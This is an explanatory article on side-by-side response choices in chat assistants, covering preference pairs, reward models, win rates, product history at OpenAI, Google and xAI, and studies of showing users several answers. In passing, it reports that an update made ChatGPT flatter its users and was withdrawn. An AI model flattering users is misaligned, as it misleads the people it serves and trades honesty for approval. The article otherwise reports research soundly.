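# Side-by-side response choices in chat assistants

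## What a side-by-side choice is and where users meet it

A side-by-side choice is a screen in a chat assistant that shows a user two or more replies to the same request and invites the user to pick the best one. OpenAI's ChatGPT has used such a screen, and Google has put one in two of its products since 2023. The developer can use the choice to test or train its models, and the user gets another answer, which is sometimes more useful than the first.

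Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT to draft a message to a landlord about a broken boiler. ChatGPT usually returns one draft, but this time it shows two, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, under the question "Which response do you prefer?" One is four blunt sentences, while the other is longer and more polite and refers to the tenancy agreement. The tenant clicks "I prefer this response" under the blunt one, and the conversation continues from there.

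### The path of one vote

Each of the two drafts is a candidate, one of the replies (or images, or designs) offered for the same request. A language model builds a reply piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one partly at random, so two runs on the same request usually give different replies. In its Cloudscape interface guidelines, Amazon Web Services compares this to reshuffling a deck of cards. A developer can also draw the candidates from two different models, or from the current version of a model and a trial version.

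The tenant reads as much of both drafts as they have patience for, then clicks one. The click records which draft they chose but not why. Paid raters get more guidance. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told raters to read both responses, explained what he meant by "helpful" and gave them a scale from 1 (option A is much better) to 8 (option B is much better), with 4 and 5 for near-ties. The tenant gets neither a definition nor a scale. But the tenant does have a broken boiler, which is unlikely to be true of a rater working through other people's prompts.

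After the user clicks, the developer can store a preference pair, which consists of the request, the candidate the user chose and the candidate they passed over. Google lists the contents of such a record in *Feedback*, its policy for Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out the company's models. Google keeps the prompt and conversation history, any uploaded files, all the response options on the screen, the vote, and technical details such as which model produced the response and under what settings. The record has to include the losing candidate, because otherwise it would show that the user accepted a response but not what they preferred it to.

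The simplest way to use preference pairs is to count them. If each pair contains one reply from the old model and one from the new, the new model's win rate is the share of pairs in which its reply was preferred. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports such a count. From 1 to 14 November 2025, the company quietly moved a growing share of its traffic to early builds of a new model and ran blind pairwise evaluations, in which the judge does not know which model produced which reply. The new model won 64.78% of the time against the previous one.

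Preference pairs can also train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a request and a reply and gives out a score. Training adjusts the scores until the replies that people chose tend to come out above the ones they passed over. In the usual set-up, the gap between two scores stands for the predicted chance that a person picks reply A over reply B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

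Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If they are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being picked. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring reply has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. If the reward model gave the polite draft the higher score and the tenant picked the blunt one, training narrows the gap or reverses it. Once trained, the reward model can score new replies that no person has read, and the developer uses those scores to make high-scoring replies more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe the same loop with hired raters in the tenant's place. A single pick therefore affects the assistant only indirectly, as one of a great many that each shift the reward model's scores a little.

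It is less certain how far ordinary users' side-by-side picks are used in this kind of training. The best public evidence concerns testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, lists "preferences in side by side comparisons" among the measures OpenAI checks when it tries a new model on a small number of people. The user feedback that the post names as a training signal is thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Cooper and Zafiroglu offer more direct evidence, reporting that OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on feedback users had sent through ChatGPT's interface about non-factual answers, together with additional labelled comparisons. That still does not establish that the training data included clicks on paired replies. Google's stated purpose for its votes, to improve its products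 and "machine learning technologies", is broad enough to cover both testing and training.

### How it differs from an A/B test

Users on OpenAI's forum often call the paired screen "A/B testing". The two overlap in practice, but in an A/B test the developer gives different users different versions and compares the groups. The tenant would see a single draft and no sign that other people were getting theirs from another model. The developer would then check which group gave more thumbs-up or used the assistant more.

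A side-by-side choice puts both versions in front of one person with one request. This removes much of the noise that arises when one group happens to ask easier questions or is in a better mood. It captures a judgement at a single moment, before the tenant has sent anything to the landlord. An A/B test can measure some of what happens later, such as whether people in one group keep coming back to rewrite their drafts. OpenAI combines the methods by running small A/B tests in which it measures side-by-side preferences along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns.

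### ChatGPT's two questions

In an earlier form of the comparison, ChatGPT showed one reply at a time. When a user disliked an answer and pressed a button to regenerate it, ChatGPT displayed the question "Was this response better or worse?" under the new answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who documented the interface as it stood in May 2023, list three options: better, the same or worse.

People also regenerate replies for reasons unrelated to quality. In the forum thread *Extend*, a GPT-4 user described regularly regenerating because of server errors, then being asked to compare the new reply with only an error message. *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy* reported the same problem and suggested a button for "The first reply had an error".

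The side-by-side screen has had at least two wordings. A user in the thread *Stupid Feature* quoted "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The same user preferred the simple like and unlike buttons of Google's assistant, Bard. Google dropped the Bard name in February 2024, so the screen was probably in use by about then. Another user, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quoted "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Which response do you prefer?", which suggests that at least one of the responses came from a model being tested. That user also pasted in GPT-4o's opinion of the practice, so the post was written after that model launched in May 2024.

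Some ChatGPT users probably still see the side-by-side choice in late 2026, though this is inferred from user reports and the lack of any announcement that it has ended. By June 2026, several people in the thread *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"* had reported losing long stretches of a conversation after picking a reply. An answer in the thread, apparently from support staff, treated the choice as a working feature and sent people to the help desk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 21 September to 30 October 2026 announce neither a new side-by-side choice nor the end of the old one. (The "side-by-side comparisons" in the 7 October entry are a layout inside a single answer.)

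### Bard's drafts and what became of them

Google offered alternative responses before it asked users to vote on them. Bard had provided three drafts of each answer since its launch in March 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Bard adds more variety to drafts* (April 2023). Users could click "view other drafts" to read them without sending the prompt again. The technology journalist Schoon, in *Google’s next Bard update brings ‘more variety’ to drafts*, observed that the other drafts often added little or nothing, except mainly on recipes and similar topics. Google responded on 21 April 2023 by making the drafts "more distinct from each other", according to its *Release Notes*.

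In July 2023 Google added another way to get a different answer, with five options that made a reply simpler, longer, shorter, more professional or more casual. Users could indicate what was wrong with the first reply instead of generating a new one at random and hoping that would fix it.

Bard introduced side-by-side voting on 27 September 2023, under the heading "Help Bard improve side by side". It would "occasionally" answer with two drafts next to each other, and the user could pick one, indicate no preference or opt out. The feature seems to have been rare at first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* (2023) showed a user's screenshot of it on 17 October, and the site's writer had not seen it in action until then. The ordinary drafts were still available behind their button, so Bard had both arrangements for a while.

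Bard became Gemini on 8 February 2024. As of April 2026, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains how to rate a reply with two buttons, Good response and Bad response, so it is unclear whether Gemini kept Bard's paired drafts.

### Google AI Studio and the other assistants

The clearest example of a live feature is in Google AI Studio. Google tells users there that they "might occasionally see a side-by-side comparison of two different responses", a system it calls Inline Preference Voting. Tech Dev Notes' *Feedback* (2026), a copy of the same policy from 26 June 2026, is mainly about Inline Preference Voting. By 29 October Google had widened the policy to include thumbs, written comments and a mode called Build Arena. Build is the part of AI Studio that turns instructions into working applications, and in Build Arena users compare applications made by different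 models. The record of a vote includes the instructions, the generated code and the app's output. Comparing two applications takes more work than comparing two paragraphs, since the user may have to run both to find their faults. Google describes all of this feedback as voluntary.

Less is known about the other large assistants. Anthropic describes feedback on its assistant, Claude, in terms of a thumbs-up and thumbs-down button. It does not mention paired replies, though Claude may still show them. xAI ran a two-week test on live Grok traffic in November 2025, but it did not describe any screen or state outright in its announcement that users cast the votes. It is unclear whether the comparisons continued after the test. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI asks users to compare replies.

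### Two jobs that pull apart

Bard's two arrangements of 2023 looked alike but had different purposes. The "view other drafts" button was for option surfacing, which means showing people alternatives so that they can find what they want or discover what it is. Our tenant may not realise that blunt is the right tone for this landlord until they see a blunt draft. Image tools that return a grid of variations do the same. The paired drafts were for preference collection, where the purpose is to get the user's vote and any benefit to the user is incidental.

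Timing is one conflict between giving users options and collecting their votes. People who want options want them on demand. But a developer that collected votes only on demand would hear mostly from people who disliked the first reply, so it has a good reason to interrupt at times it chooses. Some users resent the interruptions. The user who asked for an opt-out wrote that they delete the chat whenever the question appears, so they lose the conversation and OpenAI loses the vote.

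Alternatives are useful to the user only if they differ, but a test of a new model needs one reply from each model, however alike they are. In *Stupid Feature*, the original poster shared a pair that differed in little more than the capital letter on the first word. A choice between such replies is close to random, so it gives the developer little information, and reading both wastes the user's time. The same person had also seen pairs in which both replies were wrong. Picking the less bad one gives some information about their relative merit, but the user still has no answer, and the stored pair does not show that both replies failed. Someone else in the thread had asked ChatGPT to decide between some options and got two replies with different decisions, so they still had to choose for themselves.

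Users comparing replies may want to return to one they passed over. ChatGPT once kept the regenerated versions of an answer and let users move between them. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ZhurinovBeket noticed that the earlier versions had vanished, and a reply in the thread confirmed that "Try again" now replaces the previous answer. The suggested workaround was to type "regenerate" as a new message. If the paired screen is still live, ChatGPT still collects users' votes on replies but gives them less help browsing the alternatives.

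The deepest conflict, in my view of the evidence the one that no redesign of the screen removes, is over what a pick means.

Suppose a second tenant gets the same two drafts and picks the polite one. As a way to surface options, the choice works, because both tenants get the message they wanted. But when their picks are counted as votes, they cancel out. The developer sees a win rate of 50%, and a reward model with no information about either landlord learns to score the two tones equally, or to favour whichever one a slightly larger group chose. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

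Cooper and Zafiroglu object to preference collection on broader grounds. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the feedback features available at the time. They argue that the interface encourages quick, individual verdicts on performance and discourages discussion among users, so people help tune the model without any say in its purpose. Over three quarters of their respondents were between 18 and 34, and 63% were men, but the argument depends more on the design of the feedback buttons than on who answered the survey.

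### What a pick changes for the person who made it

The chosen reply immediately becomes part of the conversation that the model works from, so the tenant's follow-up questions build on the blunt draft.

The companies do not promise that a choice will affect the user's later conversations, so a tenant who picks the blunt draft today has no stated reason to expect blunter drafts next month. OpenAI says it reads comparisons through "aggregate metrics". Google came closest to promising a personal effect in 2023, when it told users that their feedback would make Bard "better for yourself and others", but this most naturally means a better Bard for everybody. Anthropic separates thumbs feedback from the user's ID before using it, which would make personal tailoring from that data difficult.

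The companies have also left out most of the figures an outsider would need to judge the votes. Google has said only that it asks "occasionally", in 2023 and again in 2026. In these accounts, neither Google nor OpenAI says how many people see a comparison or what share skip it. OpenAI writes that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes how a model behaves, but does not give the weights. xAI reported its 64.78% without the number of comparisons behind it. The margin of error would be about four percentage points either way with 500 votes, and about a tenth of a point with 500,000.

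## Deciding whether to show more than one answer

Leaving the votes aside, a second answer is worth showing only if it helps the reader enough to justify the extra effort. It may simply suit them better. It may show them something they want but didn't think to ask for, as a blunt draft might for the tenant with the broken boiler. Or it may contradict the first answer, so the reader learns that at least one is probably wrong. But the reader also has more text to read, is interrupted and has to choose between the answers. The choice is awkward for a factual question, because someone able to tell which answer is right would probably not have asked.

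Most of the evidence comes from outside live chat. Some researchers have studied email and writing tools that offer several phrases at once, and others have had people read several answers to one question.

### Several suggestions at once

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four short emails in an editor that suggested zero, one, three or six phrases as they typed, depending on the email. The phrases were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The longer lists helped people find wording that fitted. People accepted a suggestion 10% of the time when shown one phrase, 15% with three and 19% with six. They also edited fewer of the phrases they accepted, 18% with six against 26% with one.

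The longer lists also took longer to use. Accepting a suggestion took 2.4 seconds on average when there was one, 4.0 seconds when there were three and 5.5 when there were six. Writing a whole email took 196 seconds without suggestions, 188 with one, 209 with three and 247 with six. Only the emails with six suggestions were significantly slower, taking about 50 seconds longer than those written without any. A second chat reply can easily run to a couple of hundred words, which is much more to read than the four-word phrases suggested here.

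Non-native English speakers gained more from the longer lists, perhaps because recognising a good phrase is easier than producing one, especially in a second language. The tenant may be in a similar position if they have never written a formal complaint.

The lists may have given people ideas, as 22% of participants mentioned inspiration in open comments. Three suggestions was "just right" for 62% of participants, compared with 34% for one and 44% for six. It is harder to tell whether people found what they wanted to say or just accepted what was offered. In the birthday emails, phrases containing "lovely" were 14 times as common when people wrote unaided, while phrases like "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with suggestions. This may be because Buschek and colleagues had tuned GPT-2 on office email from the energy company Enron.

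*Choice Over Control* (2023) found that writers rated a single suggestion as more distracting and less helpful than a list of three, and felt less in control with it. The odds of a higher distraction rating were about twice as high with one suggestion. Perhaps this is because a list of three is more likely to contain something usable. Writers also found the tool more distracting when it let them type instructions to the AI, which lends a little support to the idea that picking is easier than explaining what you want. Most writers, however, did not find any version of the tool distracting.

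This evidence is weaker for chat, because a writer can ignore a pop-up phrase by continuing to type, while a chat user shown two responses is asked to choose between them. At least one ChatGPT user would rather delete the chat than choose.

People also expect to edit whole drafts, unlike phrases. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), people answering letters with the help of full-length drafts accepted the text unedited in 31 of 120 cases and discarded it entirely in only two. In most of the other cases, they presumably kept some of the draft and edited it. Because people can quickly edit the first draft, a second is most likely to be worth reading when it differs in ways that are hard to edit in, such as tone or overall approach.

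### When the answers disagree

A contradiction between two answers is useful only if people notice it and respond sensibly. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* with 252 people, using the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. In a pilot, only about 20% of people knew or guessed the answer, the United Kingdom. The researchers took one correct ChatGPT answer and one that named Germany, edited them into passages of up to 180 words with the same structure, and made reworded copies of each. Participants read one, two or three passages, answered three comprehension questions without looking anything up, and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

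Disagreement between passages lowered the AI's perceived capacity by about 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension by about 0.13. Both effects are small, and the comprehension gain appears only after a regression adjusts for factors such as how many of the passages were correct and whether a correct one came first. On raw averages, people who read conflicting passages did about as well as people who read consistent ones. People also scored higher when more of their passages were correct, so the score seems to measure both how carefully they read and whether they came away with true facts.

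Disagreement between passages raised comprehension by about 0.11 standard deviations among people who read two, but had no significant effect among people who read three. Lee and colleagues think that many people with three passages followed the majority. One participant was confident about Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages". When two passages disagree, there is no majority to follow, so the reader has to look at what they say. Three passages are also more work to read, and people may have skimmed them.

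That still does not show them which passage is right. One participant who had read a conflicting pair asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or the one that matched what they already believed. These are poor ways to settle a factual question, such as who has the most Nobel laureates.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question, a set of ten answers at once, and another set of ten with similar sentences highlighted. The researchers found no significant effect on workload, trust or how human-like the system seemed. With 19 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also suspect that participants did not read the ten answers thoroughly,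 which would explain why they did not report a significantly higher workload.

The interviews are more informative. Several participants used the answers to check one another. One, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, liked having "a little bit more confirmation", and another said that disagreement on an obscure question would lower their trust. A participant with a logic puzzle said they were more inclined to trust a single answer because they didn't know any better, but took a bunch of different answers as a sign that the model had no idea. Another participant took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable. People who had asked for advice on work-life balance minded disagreement less. One of them said they could always find something they approved of, which helps people find advice that suits them but also lets them choose the answer that repeats their own opinion.

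A more recent experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), seems at first to contradict the finding about three passages. Of its 348 participants, 260 took part in a comparison of one, three and five AI advisers. They read a short profile and predicted whether the person earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want to see a date again. They then saw the advice and could change their predictions. People predicted income correctly 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Three advisers also improved accuracy on dating but made no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task.

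The advisers were small statistical models rather than chat replies. Each was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote short explanations for their advice. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately picked models that erred on different cases, so following the majority was a decent strategy. Reading a few sentences of advice on a yes-or-no question also took much less effort than comparing three essays would. Neither advantage necessarily carries over to a chat assistant, and two replies from the same language model may well err on the same cases.

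### When the answers agree

Readers tend to give the answer that most or all of the passages support. In *One vs. Many*, 57 people started with a different answer from the one their passages agreed on, and all but three then gave the AI's answer. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 people went with the majority. Some may have been reporting what the passages said rather than what they believed, since this was also a reading test. But all seven people who started with the right answer and then read two passages that wrongly named Germany answered Germany.

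Tsuchiya and Baba found the same effect. When people had the income prediction right and most of their three advisers had it wrong, they kept their own answer 60% of the time if one adviser dissented and 21% of the time if the advisers were unanimous. Confirmation can also help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people were more likely to accept a chatbot's correct answer if another AI source confirmed it. However, a second source can also confirm a wrong answer.

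How much agreement is worth depends on how the model makes its mistakes. Suppose that on some question it gives the right answer with probability $p$, and each possible wrong answer $i$ with probability $q_i$. If two replies agree, the chance that they are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2+\sum_i q_i^2}$$

If a model is right half the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, two matching replies are right about 91% of the time. If its errors are all the same popular misconception, two matching replies are right 50% of the time, the same as a single reply.

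The logic puzzle in the study by Swoopes and colleagues shows how misleading two matching replies can be. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one set of ten GPT-4 replies that the paper reproduces, eight open by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa, though some of the eight contradict themselves later. Judged by their opening answers, 28 of the 45 possible pairs agree on Keira, one agrees on Clarissa, and 16 disagree. A user who trusted two matching replies would therefore be wrong for 28 of the 29 matching pairs.

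The pattern is not confined to GPT-4, though current models would probably solve this puzzle. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three quarters of the science questions. Its most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when agreement was high, so agreement was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose most common answer was right 52% of the time overall and 64% when agreement was high. These are graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and the error rate on everyday requests should be much lower. But a user comparing two answers side by side has less evidence of agreement than Ding had with 50.

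*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake a self-consistent error when the model gives the same wrong answer by default and in all 15 random samples. Comparing the samples cannot catch such an error because they all agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that reasoning at length before answering makes a model's errors more consistent, so a second reply is less likely to expose them.

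Taking the second reply from another model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. This overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Both conditions may well apply when a company pairs its current model with its next one.

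When two answers conflict, the user has good reason to check them. Users often learn little when the answers match, yet they may be less inclined to check than if they had seen only one. One participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues said "I wouldn't even check Google" about getting the same main answer every time.

### Which requests suit alternatives

The case for showing two candidates is strongest for matters of taste and for drafting, because users can judge the candidates by what they like or what they know about the recipient. Two candidates can differ without either being wrong, and agreement between them won't mislead the user. The writing studies support offering a few options here, though doing so takes some extra time. The main risk is that the candidates will be nearly identical. When Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers before their main experiment,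 the most common difference was that one answer paraphrased the other.

Showing more than one answer can also help when a request is ambiguous, if it has only a couple of likely readings and the answers are short. A tenant who asks an assistant to "make this letter stronger" might want it firmer or better argued, and two versions let them see which they meant.

For factual questions, the evidence mostly favours showing one answer with some help in checking it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult questions with an AI's help. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, much as they do when two passages conflict. Clickable sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, while increasing reliance on correct ones. If the tenant asks whether they can withhold rent until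 the boiler is fixed, a link to the relevant rules is more useful than a second confident answer.

Lee and colleagues are more favorable to showing alternatives. They recommend a single answer when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two answers when it is less accurate. This cut-off does not follow directly from their data, because when they resampled their results to imitate models of different accuracy, the comprehension benefit of two passages grew as accuracy rose. They stop at 90% because a highly accurate model rarely needs the check, and a second answer needlessly risks teaching the user something false. That is sensible, but a developer will seldom know how accurate a model is on a particular question.

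As a compromise, the assistant can generate a second answer without always showing it. If the two answers match, the user sees only one. If they conflict, the assistant can show both or point out the conflict. Users are still warned about conflicts but don't see matching answers that they could mistake for proof. This approach doesn't catch errors that both answers share.

Sometimes the assistant should ask a question first. None of these experiments compared showing two answers with asking a clarifying question, so the case for asking rests on reasoning. It is strongest when the assistant needs a fact that the user knows. The tenant may need two drafts to settle the tone, but they already know whether they have reported the broken boiler in writing. Their answer, a simple yes or no, affects the letter more than the tone does.

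## Choosing which candidates to show

Suppose the tenant has confirmed that they reported the broken boiler in writing, but the assistant can't tell which tone they want, so it shows two drafts. The developer can get the second draft by running the same model again, using another version of it or a different model, or asking one model for two drafts that differ in a specified way, such as tone or length. The right method depends on what the developer wants to learn from the vote and whether the tenant is supposed to benefit.

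### Two samples from one model

Sampling the same model twice requires no second system or special instructions. The votes can help train a reward model, but they can't show whether the sampled model is better than any other, because it wrote both candidates.

The two candidates are also often nearly the same, in which case a vote between them reveals little about what the user prefers. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) includes a set of GPT-4o's answers to the question "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" Of the first ten, nine are chicken dishes, two of them word for word the same, and one is a shrimp pasta, so no pair drawn from the ten would offer a vegetarian anything to cook.

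The model's probabilities may be so lopsided that sampling at random hardly matters. If the model's raw score for option A is higher than its score for option B by a gap $g$, then

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{g/T}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the software's choices are. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose at random between equally likely options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some of these tasks the gap was over 14. A gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2. Writing a letter involves hundreds of smaller choices, and some of them will go differently the second time, but this may change only the phrasing.

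The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators tend to favour replies that the untuned model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model trained on those votes will write more typical replies. The paper adds that a loss of variety is not inevitable, and that some tuned models vary more than they should.

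*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared models before and after tuning by drawing repeated answers to factual questions and grouping similar ones. With Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, all the answers fell into a single group on 1% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after. In another family of models, the figure rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4% after training on preference pairs. A third family stayed at 0.5% even after preference training, so the loss of variety depends a good deal on how developers tune the model. Liu tested fairly small open models, and the large commercial assistants may behave differently.

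Raising the temperature helped only a little. In Liu's main test, the answers to 62% of questions all fell into a single group at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 38% at 1.5.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8.

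Two replies can have a high similarity score and still express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Pairs in general passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so high scores do partly reflect repeated ideas. But a developer who discards every pair above 0.8 will lose some that offer the user a real choice.

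### Two versions, or two models

To get a fair win rate between the current version of a model and a trial version, the developer has to show what each would ordinarily write. A single vote is weak evidence of which version is better, because the worse one will sometimes write the better reply. Even a reliable win rate does not explain why one version won.

The overall win rate between two versions of an assistant may not show where the new one is better. Suppose their replies differ noticeably on one request in five, and the new version wins 75% of those comparisons. On the other requests, the replies are so alike that people choose at random. The overall win rate is then 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%. A new version that was slightly better on everything could produce the same number. If the developer showed only the pairs that differ, they would need far fewer votes, but the 75% win rate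 would apply to only a fifth of requests.

Different models often share ideas, wordings and mistakes, so using two models may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, collecting 50 replies from each. Of the 617 replies that settled on one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. If a developer drew two of those replies at random, there would be about a 72% chance that both used the river metaphor. Replies about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this is close to a worst case. People have also long compared time to a river, and neither group of researchers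 measured how varied people's answers would be.

Votes between responses from different models can rank the models, but the ranking applies only to the kinds of people who voted and the kinds of things they asked. The PRISM dataset, described below, gives some idea of how much this matters.

### What one pick is worth

The fourth method, telling a model to write candidates that differ on a named point, is the most useful when the assistant is missing one fact about what the user wants. Suppose a user asks how a heat pump works. They are equally likely to want a short answer or a long one, and the assistant does not know which.

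If the assistant shows two long answers, the user gets the length they want half the time. Their pick may show which explanation they found clearer, but it doesn't show which length they wanted. If the assistant shows one short answer and one long one, one of them is always the right length. If the pick matches the user's wish 90% of the time, the other 10% might come from careless clicks, or from users who wanted a short answer but liked an example in the long one.

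Information theory measures what the assistant learns from this in bits. One bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers, so the assistant starts with one bit of uncertainty. After the pick it can be 90% sure, and the uncertainty that remains is the entropy of 0.9:

$$H(0.9) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

The pick therefore carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits, a little over half of the one bit the assistant would get from a perfectly reliable answer to "short or long?"

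The pick carries much less information if the difference between the candidates is hard to see. Suppose the "short" answer is only a sentence shorter, and users pick the length they want 60% of the time. The entropy of a 60/40 split is about 0.97 bits, so the pick carries about 0.03 bits, roughly an eighteenth of the earlier amount. Google may have made Bard's drafts more distinct for a similar reason, although it was trying to help users rather than measure their preferences.

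Offering two answers helps less when the developer already has a good idea of which one people want. In practice, users are probably not evenly split. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three sets of preference data and found that people leaned towards wordier replies in all of them. If 80% of users want the long answer, showing only that answer satisfies 80%, and offering both raises this to 90%. The second answer adds ten percentage points instead of the 40 it would add with an even split, and the user's pick provides about 0.36 bits of information.

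### Why the developer may want a different pair

Suppose the developer has a new version of the model that explains heat pumps more clearly. Both versions normally write long answers, and when users see one from each, they choose the new version's 60% of the time.

The assistant could offer a choice of length by shortening the old version's answer. Users' picks would match the length they wanted 90% of the time if length alone decided 80% of the picks and had no effect on the other 20%. Half the users want a short answer, so the picks decided by length split evenly between the two versions. The new version still wins 60% of the remaining picks, so its overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60%, or 52%.

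The new version is as good as before, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from ten points to two. The number of votes needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 25 times as many. The pair that serves the user is therefore a poor test of the new version. Two long answers would be a better test, although the assistant learned nothing about length from them.

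The candidates don't always need to be equally long. If the new version naturally writes more, users will get longer answers after the release, so the developer also needs to know how they react to the length. But the developer should not add a difference that the released product will not have.

### PRISM

The PRISM dataset combines comparisons between models with comparisons between samples of one model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered many of them towards values or controversial subjects.

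Up to four models answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score then wrote two replies to every later message, and the participant rated both. The dataset contains 27,172 messages from participants, each with its replies and their scores.

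In Kirk and colleagues' study, the opening message allows a better comparison between models than later messages do, because several models answer it. The participant then continues with the model they liked best and compares two replies from that model. These later comparisons are less informative. Kirk and colleagues found that two replies from one model were more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and that participants scored them closer together.

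The researchers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer. This spared participants some reading and limited the effect of length on the scores, but it also means PRISM can't show whether someone would prefer a paragraph or a full page.

The rankings depended on who took part and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but much worse when people could talk about anything. In samples of 100 people, chance had a large effect on which model ranked first.

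No model was most people's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being chosen when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. If a developer gave everyone this model, most people would still not get their first choice of the four.

### Making candidates differ on purpose

PRISM got its variety from using many models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that this does not provide enough variety, and that one model with better instructions can provide more. They give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model never offers the religious reply, users' votes can't show that anyone wanted it.

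To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose from four replies to everyday requests, including three that the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose replies in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. The models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

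Drawing four replies from the same model did not add much variety in the values expressed. On average, 15% of sets of four contained at least one reply that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that emphasised economic and physical security. Raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four replies at once and to "generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each kind of reply becomes less likely once the set already includes one. The two figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction did not mention either value.

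Writing the candidates together probably matters, because the model can take the first reply into account when it writes the second, which it cannot do when the two are sampled separately. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes a related technique, verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several candidates and their probabilities in a single call. Liu cites a finding that verbalized sampling recovers about two thirds of the variety of an untuned model.

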